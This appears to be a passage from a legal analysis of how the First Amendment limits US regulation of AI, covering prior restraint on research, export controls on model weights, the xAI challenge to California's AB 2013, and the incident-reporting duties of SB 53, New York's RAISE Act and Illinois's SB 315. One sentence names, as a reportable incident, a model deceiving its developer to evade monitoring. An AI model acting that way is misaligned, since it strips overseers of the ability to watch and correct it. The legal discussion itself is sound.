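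Mark and Scher call this a classic prior restraint and accept that courts would presume it unconstitutional. They also conclude from the Pentagon Papers that a statute that only let officials label research would do little to stop a determined publisher. The study was already classified when the *Times* got it, but the government still had to ask a court for an order blocking publication. To get such an order, the government would need hard evidence of the kind of damage that Stewart described. Mark and Scher wrote in September 2025 that nobody had yet demonstrated AI destruction. The Hugging Face break-in weakens that statement, but it would not help the government show that a particular paper was dangerous.

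The scheme's deeper problem is that the research Mark and Scher would most want to keep secret has the strongest claim to First Amendment protection. They suggest that if chips are the fissile material of the future, algorithmic advances are the nuclear science, but they also think the First Amendment probably protects algorithms.

If a university team found a training method that halved the cost of building a language model, the method might bring a dangerous model closer, but it would also make medical and translation models cheaper. Any harm would depend on what other people later chose to train and how they used it, so the damage would hardly be "direct". Publishing a set of prompts that defeated a popular model's safeguards could cause immediate harm, but the developer could fix the flaw, so the government could justify a delay of weeks at most. A paper giving the exact genetic changes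 that let a lethal virus spread between people would be much closer to Morland's article, and a court might well stop it. By this standard, the government could suppress some research on weapons but very little general research on AI.

A born-secret rule for AI would make this problem worse. Atomic weapons are a fairly narrow subject, and a physicist usually knows when a calculation concerns them. A rule covering anything that greatly advances AI capabilities would apply to work in thousands of offices and university departments, and many researchers could not tell whether they were breaking it.

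Enforcement would also be difficult. Mark and Scher note that prosecutors often avoid trials over leaked secrets because the evidence may reveal more of them. In 2023, classified assessments of the war in Ukraine circulated on Discord before the FBI arrested the man who posted them. Someone who obtains a secret about AI training may be able to start using it on an ordinary computer, without the rare materials needed to use a secret about bomb design.

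### Asking scientists to keep quiet

Scientists can also keep secrets voluntarily, which raises no First Amendment problem. Mark and Scher recount that physicists began doing so before the government required it, reportedly led by Leo Szilard. In 1940 they withheld a measurement showing that graphite would work well in a nuclear reactor. German scientists made the same measurement, got it wrong and turned to heavy water, but they could never obtain enough of it.

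A government may ask for similar restraint as long as it does not turn the request into a threat. A US biosecurity advisory board once asked the journals *Science* and *Nature* to remove key parts of two papers on strains of bird flu that could spread between mammals. *The Limits of Government Regulation of Science* concludes that the request was constitutional, but that forcing the journals to comply would usually have been an unconstitutional prior restraint. It describes properly classified research as the clearest case in which the government may restrict publication, but calls it arguably unconstitutional to make a grant conditional on official review of unclassified papers.

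The government might try to avoid a dispute over publication by stopping the research itself. Ram, writing in the *Iowa Law Review*, argues that courts should apply constitutional scrutiny whenever the government regulates scientific inquiry in order to suppress knowledge. On this view, a rule requiring sealed laboratories for virus experiments is sound if its purpose is to contain the virus, but a ban on the same experiments because of what people might learn from them is suspect. By the same reasoning, a law requiring developers to isolate a model during an experiment would be much more likely to survive a constitutional challenge than a law banning the experiment to keep its result unknown.

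### Bloomfield on biological data and trade secrets

The Federation of American Scientists warned Warren in 1979 that genetic engineering might one day reveal means of destruction that nobody ought to publish. Doni Bloomfield, who defended SB 1047 in Lawfare, also works on biosecurity and has proposed controls to address that danger. In *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026) note that an AI model needs suitable training data to become competent. If researchers restrict the most dangerous pathogen data, developers will find it harder to build a model that can design a pathogen. Fordham University's *Could AI Be Used to Make Bioweapons?* describes a related blueprint that Bloomfield and others published in *Science*. The blueprint covers new biological data and borrows from policies that protect people whose genetic data is used in research.

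This restriction is much narrower than classifying AI research. It covers particular datasets, and the privacy policies it copies let approved researchers use sensitive data without making the data public. Scientists could still publish their conclusions, and almost nobody needs the raw measurements to take part in a political debate. But the data are scientific information, and a law forbidding a private laboratory to publish its own measurements would still face a serious First Amendment challenge. The government could more easily defend a condition on data it had paid for, although the doubts about grant conditions would apply here too.

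*Export Controls as Intellectual Property Regulation* (Bloomfield, 2026) shows that for more than a century the government has used export controls to manage the security risks of inventions made outside government, including those in patent applications and trade secrets. Bloomfield's history explains how the government has controlled so much private information with little litigation. Companies already record and guard their trade secrets to make money from them, which makes it easier for the government to regulate who may receive them. A company that wants to keep its weights secret has little reason to object on free-speech grounds when the government orders it to do so. The constitutional conflict begins when the company or one of its researchers wants to publish.

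In *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity* (2025), Bloomfield, Joe Khawam and Tim Schnabel argue that rules meant to prevent the spread of bioweapons may be increasing that risk. The rules restrict proprietary information about pathogens, and sharing it with a foreign national counts as an export even inside the United States. An AI developer may therefore need a licence before a foreign colleague can help test what information about pathogens its model can provide.

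### What export rules exempt

The Commerce Department's Export Administration Regulations govern what Americans may send abroad. They also cover "deemed exports", in which someone in the United States releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign national. But they exempt software that its owner has already distributed widely, an exemption that the *Harvard Law Review*'s *Is Access to Fable an Export?* traces to First Amendment values.

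Because of the exemption, an engineer who shows a controlled file to one foreign colleague may need a licence, but one who has put the same kind of file on a public website generally does not. This difference makes sense if the rules are meant to stop companies from passing secrets to foreign buyers, but much less sense if the government fears that anyone might get the file.

In early 2024 the Commerce Department was reportedly considering export controls on some AI systems, and one of its agencies asked for comments on open weights. A comment led by the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT) and Mozilla warned that such controls might violate the First Amendment and "unconstitutionally hinder scientific dialogue". CDT (2024) said in a separate comment that published models have many benefits that hosted ones lack, much as open-source software does. The Abundance Institute's *Public Interest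 Comment* (2024) made a similar constitutional argument and said that open models help non-profits and increase competition.

Rozenshtein replied that a control on weights leaves the research papers and source code free, so scientists can still exchange ideas. That is a good answer if readers can test the ideas from the paper and code alone, but for a frontier model they usually can't, because they can't afford to train a copy. If a company reports that it has removed a model's knowledge of pathogens, an outside scientist may need the weights to check. The comment is therefore a much stronger defence of researchers who need to inspect a model than of a general right to distribute weights, since most people who download a model want to run it.

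### Export controls on weights since 2025

The Biden administration made the first attempt to control model weights as a category in January 2025, in its last days. Its AI Diffusion Rule mainly limited exports of advanced chips, but it also controlled the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The weight control exempted published weights and the weights of closed models less powerful than the best open model. The government thus avoided a First Amendment dispute with people who publish models, and did not ask companies to guard abilities already available in models anyone could download.

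The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it was withdrawing the rule, but did not formally do so until November 2026. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the new rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security that withdrew it, confirms that the government had never enforced it. The new rule took effect on November 19, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026). It restricts chips and the foreign data centres that rent out computing power to Chinese companies, but does not restore the control on weights.

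In a letter of June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to deny foreign nationals, wherever they were, access to the models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI Industry?*, say that this was the first American export control on an AI model rather than on chips. Anthropic cut off all its customers because it could not sort them by nationality in real time. By the start of July the government had reversed its decision on Fable 5.

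The *Harvard Law Review* essay questions whether the letter was lawful even apart from the First Amendment. A person who sends a prompt gets an answer and never sees the weights, so the company has arguably not released the model to anyone. Commerce could reply that a rival can collect a huge number of answers and train a copy on them, but the regulations do not treat a potential disclosure as a release.

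Under a rule mentioned in the essay, object code is exempt from the definition of a deemed export. This complicates the case for controls, because supporters often liken weights to object code to make weights look less like speech. If Commerce accepted the comparison, a company could apparently give its weights to foreign staff in the United States without a licence. According to the essay, though, access to weights probably does count as a release of technology.

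As of early December 2026, the United States has no general export control on weights. The government can still send a company an individual letter. It can also use catch-all rules, which CSET's *Don't Forget the Catch-All* describes as long-standing. These forbid anyone from exporting American software or technology that they know will support work on missiles or on nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. A rule based on that knowledge is easier to defend than a ban on publication, for the same reason that courts accept laws against knowingly helping a particular criminal. But it would rarely apply to a developer who posts weights publicly without knowing who downloads them.

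Export controls also restrict what Americans may say to foreign colleagues. The June letter applied to foreign nationals, a term it defined to exclude citizens and lawful residents. Graylin and Rosenwasser argue that the letter shut most engineers at American laboratories out of their own models, since up to 70 per cent of technical staff were born abroad. This overstates its effect, because many foreign-born engineers are citizens or lawful residents. Still, a team with even a few members on temporary visas could not discuss a controlled model freely. American engineers could challenge such a rule on the basis of their own right to speak, whatever rights their foreign colleagues have.

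### Whether a ban makes sense after release

A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte, which someone can copy over an ordinary one-gigabit connection in about two and a quarter hours. In *Progressive*, the government got its first order a day after filing the lawsuit. By the time a judge could act against a new open-weight release, people in many countries would have the file.

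A later ban can still limit a model's use. Tech Policy Press's *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* argues that most people get models from platforms such as Hugging Face or run them on servers rented from Amazon, Google or Microsoft, all of which a US ban can reach. Copies of the file would remain elsewhere, but ordinary companies and users would avoid them. This argument is more persuasive for large models than for small ones, because few people own the hardware needed to run a frontier model. The article concedes that the real gap in a ban's reach is foreign companies and data centres.

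The government would therefore have to say whom it was trying to stop. A ban enforced through American platforms might keep a dangerous model away from an impulsive amateur, but it would do almost nothing to stop a foreign intelligence service that had already saved a copy. A court could ask for evidence that the ban reduces the specific danger the government described.

Foreign models pose a similar difficulty. The day after the June letter, the Chinese company Z.ai released its GLM-5.2 model for public download. Graylin and Rosenwasser report that Chinese open-weight models had by then reached about 61 per cent of usage among the top models on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models. If a foreign model with the same dangerous ability is freely available, an American developer can argue that a ban on its own weights burdens expression and protects nobody. If the American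 model is far ahead, that argument fails until a foreign model catches up. A carefully written law would, like the Diffusion Rule, compare a model with the best one already public, and would lift the restriction once a public model matched it.

The government's position after publication is even weaker for a paper. Readers remember its ideas and can restate them in their own words, and no platform can withdraw them. The government accepted this when it dropped its case against *The Progressive*.

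### Whether hosted access is enough

When a law restricts how people communicate without regard to content, courts ask whether it leaves them other adequate ways to communicate. For most users, the cloud access Rozenshtein points to is an adequate alternative. Someone who wants help with an essay or a tax form gets nearly the same answers from a hosted model as from a downloaded one, so they lose little if the weights stay private.

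But an alternative has to serve the speaker's purpose. In *City of Ladue v. Gilleo* (1994), the Supreme Court struck down a Missouri town's ban on most residential signs because handing out leaflets or buying an advertisement was no real substitute for a cheap sign in a resident's window. A researcher can't examine a model's internal workings through a chat interface. A lawyer or journalist may need to run a model without sending confidential documents to a company. Hosted access also lasts only as long as the host and the government allow it. In June 2026, a single letter ended access to two models for all users, including Americans.

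A legislature could address much of this by letting outside researchers study the weights on secure servers and publish what they find, and by protecting users from suddenly losing access for reasons unrelated to the danger. With those provisions, a ban on distributing the weights of the most dangerous models would leave scientists and ordinary users with most of what they need. But if the government withheld the weights and also restricted foreigners' hosted access, as Commerce tried to do, it could not cite hosted access as the alternative for an American who wanted to work with a colleague abroad.

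## How courts test laws that force AI companies to disclose information

A disclosure law compels speech, which the First Amendment can forbid even when the required statement is true and the company remains free to sell its model and keep its weights. North Carolina once required professional fundraisers to tell potential donors what share of past donations had reached the charities, a figure donors might well have wanted. In *Riley v. National Federation of the Blind* (1988), the Supreme Court applied strict scrutiny and struck down the requirement, because a law that makes someone say something changes the content of their speech.

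Courts treat required food labels and drug warnings as commercial speech and apply a milder test to them. Few would survive the stricter one. Whether a disclosure law is upheld therefore depends on whether the required statement counts as commercial speech and, if it does, on whether the court uses the *Central Hudson* test or *Zauderer* review.

### The two tests for commercial speech

In the 1970s New York's utility regulator banned advertising that promoted the use of electricity. Central Hudson Gas & Electric sued, and in 1980 the Supreme Court decided the case in four steps that courts still follow:

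1. The speech must concern a lawful activity and not be misleading, or the state may simply ban it. The company's advertisements passed.
2. The state's interest must be substantial. Saving energy was.
3. The law must directly advance that interest. The ban did, since advertising raises demand.
4. The law must not be more extensive than necessary. The ban failed here, because it also stopped advertisements for equipment that could save energy, such as heat pumps.

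A later ruling relaxed the fourth step to require only a reasonable fit between the law and its goal. But the state still has to show that the law works and doesn't go much further than it needs to.

Philip Zauderer, an Ohio lawyer, advertised that clients who lost would owe no legal fees, but he didn't mention that they might owe court costs. Ohio disciplined him, and in 1985 the Supreme Court upheld the discipline for that omission, reasoning that an advertiser has little constitutional interest in withholding a fact from customers. Under *Zauderer* review, a court asks whether the required statement is purely factual and uncontroversial, whether it is reasonably related to a substantial government interest, and whether the duty is unjustified or so burdensome that it would discourage protected speech.

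Courts uphold most laws that they review under *Zauderer*. Under *Central Hudson*, a company can argue that less disclosure would have achieved the state's goal, and the state has to respond with evidence.

Both tests come from advertising cases, where courts usually define commercial speech as speech that does no more than propose a sale. A report a company publishes only because the law requires it does not fit that definition well. The Ninth Circuit has therefore extended the category to cover information about an actual or potential transaction. An Oregon law made drug companies report on their prices to a state agency, which published whatever was not a trade secret. In *Pharm. Research & Mfrs. of Am. v. Stolfi* (2025), the Ninth Circuit majority treated these reports as commercial speech, although drug prices are a political issue and no company would have volunteered the information.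 Judge Carlos Bea, dissenting in part, thought that making a company explain its pricing strategy compelled non-commercial speech and failed strict scrutiny.

### "Uncontroversial" after *NIFLA*

In *National Institute of Family and Life Advocates v. Becerra* (*NIFLA*, 2018), the Supreme Court ruled 5–4 against two California disclosure requirements for crisis pregnancy centres, which are clinics, often religious, that try to persuade women not to have abortions. Licensed centres had to post a notice that the state offered free or low-cost services, including abortion, and give a telephone number. Unlicensed centres had to state that they were unlicensed.

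The Court refused to apply *Zauderer* to the first notice because it described the state's services rather than the clinic's own, and because it concerned abortion, "anything but an 'uncontroversial' topic". A statement can therefore be entirely true and still not qualify for *Zauderer* review. The second notice failed even under *Zauderer*. California had no evidence that women were mistaking the centres for licensed clinics, and a billboard reading only "Choose Life" would have had to carry a 29-word government statement in as many as 13 languages.

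The Court also said that it was not questioning health and safety warnings long considered permissible, or factual and uncontroversial disclosures about commercial products. That sentence should have limited the decision's effect on ordinary labelling laws. But *NIFLA* left open whether a statement is controversial whenever its topic is, or only when the statement itself takes a side.

The Ninth Circuit has upheld one warning about a disputed risk and rejected another. In 2019 it upheld a Berkeley ordinance that made shops warn customers that carrying a phone in a pocket might expose them to more radiation than federal guidelines allow. People disagreed about the danger, but the court found that the notice didn't force retailers to take sides in a heated political dispute. Four years later, in *NAWG v. Rob Bonta*, it rejected a cancer warning for the weedkiller glyphosate because reputable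 scientists disagreed about the risk. Judge Mary Schroeder dissented, objecting that the majority had taken its rule from a case about access to abortion, when the Supreme Court had given no guidance on product warnings.

Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026) trace this drift in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, written for the Institute for Law & AI, a research organisation. They conclude that the doctrine has become unsettled on both what counts as commercial speech and which test then applies. Some courts treat *Zauderer* as the ordinary rule for compelled commercial disclosures. Others start with *Central Hudson* and skip the *Zauderer* question if the law passes that test. A minority of judges would confine *Zauderer* to correcting misleading advertisements, the only setting where the Supreme Court has clearly applied it.

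### Two California laws blocked in 2024

California's AB 587 required large social-media companies to publish their terms of service and to send the attorney general regular reports on how they moderated posts. The reports had to cover subjects the state chose, including hate speech, racism, misinformation and radicalisation. X Corp., which runs the platform X, sued. A district court applied *Zauderer* and let the law stand.

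In *X Corp. v. Bonta*, the Ninth Circuit reversed that ruling in September 2024. The panel held that requiring reports on these categories compelled non-commercial speech and would probably fail strict scrutiny. It accepted that a company's existing terms and policies might be commercial speech, since they tell users what service they are getting. But the reports also required a company to reveal whether it thought a given post was racist or misleading, and what it thought should happen to such posts. This objection applied equally to every company the law covered, so the panel allowed a facial challenge.

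The other ruling, *NetChoice v. Bonta*, came a few weeks earlier and concerned the online privacy law that was an early exception to the difficulties *Moody* created for facial challenges. (A 2025 ruling of the same name concerned a different law, on social-media feeds.) The law required a company launching a service that children were likely to use to first report on whether the service's design could expose them to harmful material, and to plan how to reduce the risk. The panel held that this made businesses give opinions about what content harms children and then act on those opinions, which in effect made them censors for the state. It applied strict scrutiny and found that the state had less restrictive options, such as encouraging companies to offer voluntary filters.

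The requirement to produce these reports failed even though they went to the attorney general on request and not to the public. The panel sent other parts of the act back for closer review, and in March 2025 the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California granted a second injunction in *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta* (2025).

In both cases, the state had chosen a disputed category, such as "misinformation" or "harmful", and required the company to apply it to other people's speech. Neither ruling forbids a state from asking a company what it does.

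### What AB 2013 requires

California's training-data law, AB 2013, took effect on January 1, 2026. A developer that offers a generative AI system to Californians, free or for payment, must post a "high-level summary" of the datasets it used. The duty covers systems released since January 2022. The law lists twelve topics that the summary has to include:

- the sources or owners of the datasets;
- how the datasets further the system's intended purpose;
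- roughly how many data points they contain;
- the types of data points;
- whether any of the data are under copyright, trademark or patent;
- whether the developer bought or licensed them;
- whether they include personal information;
- whether they include aggregate information about consumers;
- whether the developer cleaned or modified the data, and why;
- when the data were collected;
- when the developer first used them;
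- whether the developer used synthetic data, meaning data generated artificially.

The law exempts systems used solely for security, for operating aircraft, or for national defence. Sokhansanj (2026) writes in *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)* that it has no enforcement clause of its own, so the attorney general would probably have to rely on California's general statute against unfair competition. OpenAI and Anthropic posted their training data summaries without suing. Sokhansanj describes both summaries as general, especially OpenAI's.

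xAI, the maker of the chatbot Grok, sued on December 29, 2025. It filed in the Central District of California, as the caption of its own motion shows, although Sokhansanj and Arnold put the case in the Northern District. The company has also gone to court against Colorado's AI law.

xAI's *Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026) makes three constitutional claims. One is that the state would be taking its property without compensation, because information about its datasets is a trade secret that disclosure would destroy. Another is that the law is too vague, since a developer cannot tell whether a "high-level summary" means 100 words or 100 pages. The third is that the law compels speech and must face strict scrutiny.

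For its speech claim, xAI relied on *Riley*, *NIFLA* and *X Corp.* to argue that AB 2013 dictates the content of a message it does not want to give. xAI somewhat overstated *NIFLA*, because the Court found that the licensed clinics' notice failed even intermediate scrutiny and did not need to apply a stricter test. xAI also said that the law discriminates by viewpoint, citing the exemptions and a state senate analysis that spoke of data "riddled with implicit and explicit biases". It argued that California was trying to change what Grok says by exposing the data.

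### Judge Bernal's ruling

On March 4, 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend California's AI training disclosure law while the case went on. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) sets out his First Amendment reasoning at length.

Bernal found that the summaries were probably commercial speech because they help people choose among AI models. For example, someone who wants medical answers may want to know whether a model was trained on medical data. Some customers might use a summary to avoid a model they suspect of political bias, which he thought they were entitled to do. He saw nothing in the statute that would let California censor a model because of its data.

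He dismissed the remark about biased data because it came from the California Labor Federation, which supported the bill, and not from a legislator. That addresses only part of xAI's evidence, because the motion also cites an earlier page of the same analysis, which describes the purpose of helping to "identify and mitigate biases". Even so, a law that lets customers look for bias is different from one that tells a developer which views to remove. The exemptions are even weaker evidence, since a state can exempt military systems from a consumer law without favoring anyone's opinions.

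Bernal then chose *Central Hudson* over *Zauderer*. He was inclined to think the summaries were factual and uncontroversial, but noted that the Supreme Court had rarely applied *Zauderer* outside misleading advertising. This choice is the least convincing part of the ruling. In the Berkeley phone case, the Ninth Circuit had directly held that *Zauderer* applies even when the state is not trying to prevent deception, and that holding binds district judges in California. Bernal relied on a Supreme Court remark about an older case, which had applied *Central Hudson* to advertising that was not misleading. But that case concerned limits on what lawyers could say in advertisements, not a duty to add facts.

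Applying *Central Hudson*, the judge thought it "strains credulity" to suggest that no consumer could learn anything useful from the summaries. But he also thought that evidence might later show that they were of little use or that the law required more disclosure than necessary. He wrote that xAI had shown "a distinct possibility of prevailing on the merits", but not the likelihood of success required to suspend a law before trial.

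The vagueness claim also failed at this stage. The list of twelve topics made the phrase "high-level summary" clear enough, and xAI had used the word "dataset" throughout its complaint without apparent difficulty. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes Bernal's criticism that the company resorted to "generalizations and hypotheticals" about the industry. That suggests xAI might do better at trial by showing in detail what one of its own summaries would reveal.

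### The appeal

xAI, which now calls itself SpaceXAI, appealed. It argues that commercial speech covers only a proposal to do business, that a summary which it would rather not publish serves no economic motive of its own, and that *Stolfi* concerned reports to an agency and not statements to the public.

These arguments and the replies to them appear in *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2026), which Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology (LASST) filed in July with 28 scholars and organisations. LASST works for legal limits on dangerous technology, and its allies include some First Amendment scholars. The brief compares the summaries to an ingredients list and notes that xAI's lawyer made the same comparison at the hearing, when arguing that the data were trade secrets. As for motive, courts treat tobacco health warnings as commercial speech even though no tobacco company wants to print them.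 In *Stolfi*, the agency passed the companies' reports on to the public, so the distinction xAI draws is slight.

LASST wants *Zauderer* review, and within the Ninth Circuit it has the stronger argument because of the phone case. Its Supreme Court authority is weaker. It cites *Moody*, where the Court mentioned *Zauderer* when telling the lower courts how to examine the disclosure duties in the Florida and Texas laws. The Court did not question the test, but it did not decide how far the test extends. LASST also cites a 2015 decision by the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, to show that a state has an interest in informing the market. But the companies won that case. The court refused to apply *Zauderer* to a rule on minerals from war zones because the rule had nothing to do with advertising, and xAI could cite the decision for that point.

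The Knight First Amendment Institute, which usually argues against restrictions on speech, also supports California. In its brief, described in *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), the institute asks for relaxed review of laws that help accurate product information circulate, and says xAI has not shown an undue burden. This fits the listener argument for protecting outputs, since facts about how a company made a model are valuable to its users too. A benefit to listeners did not save the disclosure rule in *Riley*, where donors would also have gained from knowing the fundraiser's figures. But a fundraiser had to give those figures during an appeal for a cause, where they could undermine the message, while an AI developer posts its summary on a web page.

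Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports that some of the law's defenders fear a broad ruling for xAI could also threaten California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, which require safety disclosures. Chris MacKenzie of Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, put the company's chance of winning at "probably pretty low" but thought a win would have severe consequences. The low estimate seems right for this stage, because only a larger bench of the Ninth Circuit or the Supreme Court could overrule *Stolfi* or the phone case, and a three-judge panel cannot. xAI's speech claim also challenges the law as applied to the company itself, so the court could rule for it on narrow grounds. The larger risk is at the Supreme Court, where a request to put *Stolfi* on hold was already pending in July.

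The Ninth Circuit heard argument on November 18, 2026, and had not ruled by early December. On November 9, another panel of the court decided a case about greenhouse gases that may matter more than anything in the briefs.

### Emissions figures and climate forecasts

*Chamber of Commerce v. Sanchez* concerned two California laws on climate disclosure. SB 253 requires companies with more than $1 billion in annual revenue to report their emissions in three categories, called scopes. For a chain of bakeries, Scope 1 would be emissions from the gas it burns in its ovens, and Scope 2 would be emissions from generating the electricity it buys. Scope 3 would be all other emissions along the chain, from fertilising the wheat to toasting the bread. SB 261 requires companies with more than $500 million in revenue to report every two years on the financial risks climate change poses to them.

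On November 9, a divided panel allowed Scope 1 and 2 emissions reporting to continue but held that the Scope 3 requirement and all of SB 261 probably violate the First Amendment. Like Bernal's ruling, this was a decision about who is likely to win, not a final judgment.

Judge Jacqueline Nguyen's majority opinion treated the Scope 1 and 2 figures as commercial speech. According to WilmerHale's *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed* (2026), the majority reasoned that the figures are facts about a company's own operations, that they bear on investors' decisions much as "product warnings" bear on shoppers', and that no company has to "attribute culpability" or endorse the state's climate policy. The panel applied intermediate scrutiny and did not decide whether *Zauderer* review would have been enough. It accepted that California had substantial interests in informing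 investors and cutting emissions, and credited studies in which this kind of mandatory reporting reduced emissions by about 7 to 8 per cent.

California also said it was preventing companies from misleading people with green advertising, but the panel found no adequate support for this justification in the record, according to Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026).

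The Scope 3 requirement failed because it concerns the activities of third parties. The panel thought these activities too far removed from the reporting company's own business for the disclosures to be commercial speech, so it applied strict scrutiny. A company would have to collect figures from suppliers or estimate them from industry averages, and neither method was accurate enough to justify the requirement. The state also had no evidence that Scope 3 reports reduce emissions. It could have encouraged voluntary reports or published its own estimates instead.

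SB 261 had a different problem. It required a company to predict future legislation, lawsuits and damage to its reputation, and to explain how climate change should affect its strategy. The panel said this compelled "subjective ideological assessments" on a contested question.

The reasoning on Scope 3 is hard to reconcile with some older cases. The D.C. Circuit upheld country-of-origin labels on beef under *Zauderer*, even though those labels report where someone else raised the cattle. Information can still be commercial when it comes from a supplier. The panel argued more convincingly that the Scope 3 figures were unreliable and of little use to investors.

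### Where AB 2013 falls

In June, Sokhansanj and Arnold wrote that courts might be drawing an unspoken line between disclosures that make a product look harmful and those that simply explain how it works. The line in *Sanchez* seems slightly different. The panel let the state require companies to disclose their emissions, even though high emissions make a company look bad and the panel compared the figures to warnings. It distinguished between questions a company could answer from its own records and those that required it to form a judgment on a disputed matter. That is closer to the two researchers' advice that legislators ask for facts about the product and not make companies adopt the government's framing of a contested issue.

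The table applies this distinction to sentences that a law might make a developer publish. The conclusions in the last column are inferences from *Sanchez* and *X Corp.*, since neither case was about AI.

| Statement | What the developer has to do | Likely treatment |
|---|---|---|
| "We trained on web pages collected from 2021 to 2025." | Report its own records | Commercial speech, like Scope 1 |
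| "The owners of those pages agreed to this." | Find out or estimate what millions of other people did | Doubtful, like Scope 3 |
| "We removed hateful posts to protect younger users." | Report an action and give a reason for it | Depends on who chose the word "hateful" |
| "Our data make the model politically biased." | Judge itself by a contested standard | Non-commercial, like SB 261 |

Most of AB 2013's topics call for sentences of the first kind. The law requires a developer to disclose what data it used, not how the people who wrote the data behaved. That makes Scope 3 a poor comparison, though xAI could argue that the two are alike because nearly all training data come from third parties. A developer may not know who owns every page in a collection of billions, but it can say where it got the collection. On copyright, it has to say only whether the datasets include any protected material,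 which a large collection of web pages almost certainly does.

The ninth topic, on cleaning the data, is the most open to attack. LASST says that there is no controversy about why developers clean data, which is true when they delete duplicates but less true when they filter out racist text or change the balance of political sources. *X Corp.* protected platforms from having to explain choices of that kind. AB 2013 is still easier to defend than the law in that case, because the developer describes its own filter in its own words. If the attorney general rejected a short answer and demanded to know how the developer defined racism, the developer would have a good as-applied claim.

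Under *Sanchez*, developers that sell nothing are in a stronger position than xAI, which sells access to Grok. AB 2013 covers free systems, which would include a model that a university laboratory releases to support its research. Bernal called the summaries commercial because they help customers compare products in a market. A laboratory with nothing to sell could argue that it has no customers and that the state is compelling statements about its research.

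### Too general to help, or too detailed to be fair

The most serious objection in xAI's court papers applies even if the court does not use strict scrutiny. The company says that consumers judge a model by how well it performs and can do little with a description of its data, while xAI's competitors could make good use of one. It would rather publish test results, as it already does in documents called model cards. It also objects that the duty covers models released as far back as 2022, including some that few people still use.

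Under *Central Hudson*, California can't defend the law by combining the light burden of a vague summary with the large benefit of a precise one. If a summary as general as OpenAI's is enough, the burden is small, but customers learn little beyond the fact that the model was trained on a lot of text, and the state would have difficulty showing that this directly advances its interest. If the law requires enough detail to be useful to customers, that detail may also be useful to rivals, which would make the burden heavier.

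In *Sanchez*, the panel relied on studies of what emissions reports achieve when it upheld the Scope 1 and 2 emissions-reporting requirements, which makes the lack of comparable figures for training-data summaries a more pressing problem. LASST offers plausible examples, such as artists who want to know whether a developer paid for its data and financial advisers who have to justify the tools they use, but no measurements. If the Ninth Circuit applies *Zauderer*, a reasonable connection to consumers' interests will probably be enough. If it applies *Central Hudson*, California may keep the law in force for now but have trouble defending it at trial.

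The best reply is that customers can rely on others to read the summaries for them. Few shoppers understand every ingredient on a packet, but a doctor or a journalist can read the list and warn those who should avoid the product. In December 2023, for example, the Stanford Internet Observatory reported finding child sexual abuse images in data used to train image generators. A school choosing an AI tool might reasonably want to avoid any model trained on that data. It could do so if developers named the public datasets they used, but not if they wrote only "publicly available images".

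That suggests a level of detail that California could defend. The attorney general, who had issued no guidance by January 2026, could ask developers to name the public datasets they use and describe the private ones by type. xAI would then not have to reveal the exclusive sources that it says give it an advantage. If xAI objected that even its choice of public data is a secret, it would have to show a court how a rival could benefit from knowing that Grok was trained on a collection anyone can download.

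## Safety frameworks, risk assessments and incident reports

A training-data summary describes material a developer has already used, whereas California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 also require developers to describe disasters that may never happen and their plans for preventing them. New York and Illinois copied much of California's wording, but a challenge to each law would go to a different federal appeals court, and the Ninth Circuit's disclosure rulings would bind only the judges hearing the California case.

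### What the three laws require

All three laws apply to anyone who has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning. They define catastrophic risk much as the FRONTIER Act does, with the same thresholds of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The heavier duties apply only to large developers, meaning those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

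SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires a large developer to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe how the developer approaches ten topics, such as setting thresholds for dangerous capabilities, protecting unreleased weights and managing the risks of models it uses internally. If the developer makes a material change to the framework, it has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification.

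Developers must also publish a transparency report with each new frontier model. Smaller developers need only include basic facts such as the release date, the languages the model supports and its intended uses. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. They may redact trade secrets and anything that would endanger security, but must explain what kind of material they removed and why.

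Other information goes only to the state. Large developers send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. Every frontier developer must report "critical safety incidents". These include deaths or injuries that result from stolen weights or from losing control of a model. They also include cases where a model deceives its developer to evade monitoring, if the deception shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. The public cannot obtain the reports through a records request, but the office will publish anonymised totals.

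New York's amended RAISE Act requires a framework that describes "in detail" how the company handles each topic (New York State Senate, *An Act to amend the general business law*, 2026). Illinois went further and became the first state to require independent audits, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor reports whether the developer has substantially complied, explains any material deviation and assesses the developer's internal controls.

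| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; frameworks and audits from January 2028 |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after learning enough to reasonably believe one has occurred | 72 hours, on the same basis |
| If an incident threatens imminent death or serious injury | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
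| Independent audit | No | No | Yearly, with a redacted report published within 30 days |
| Maximum penalty per violation | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million for later ones | $1 million, then $3 million for later ones |

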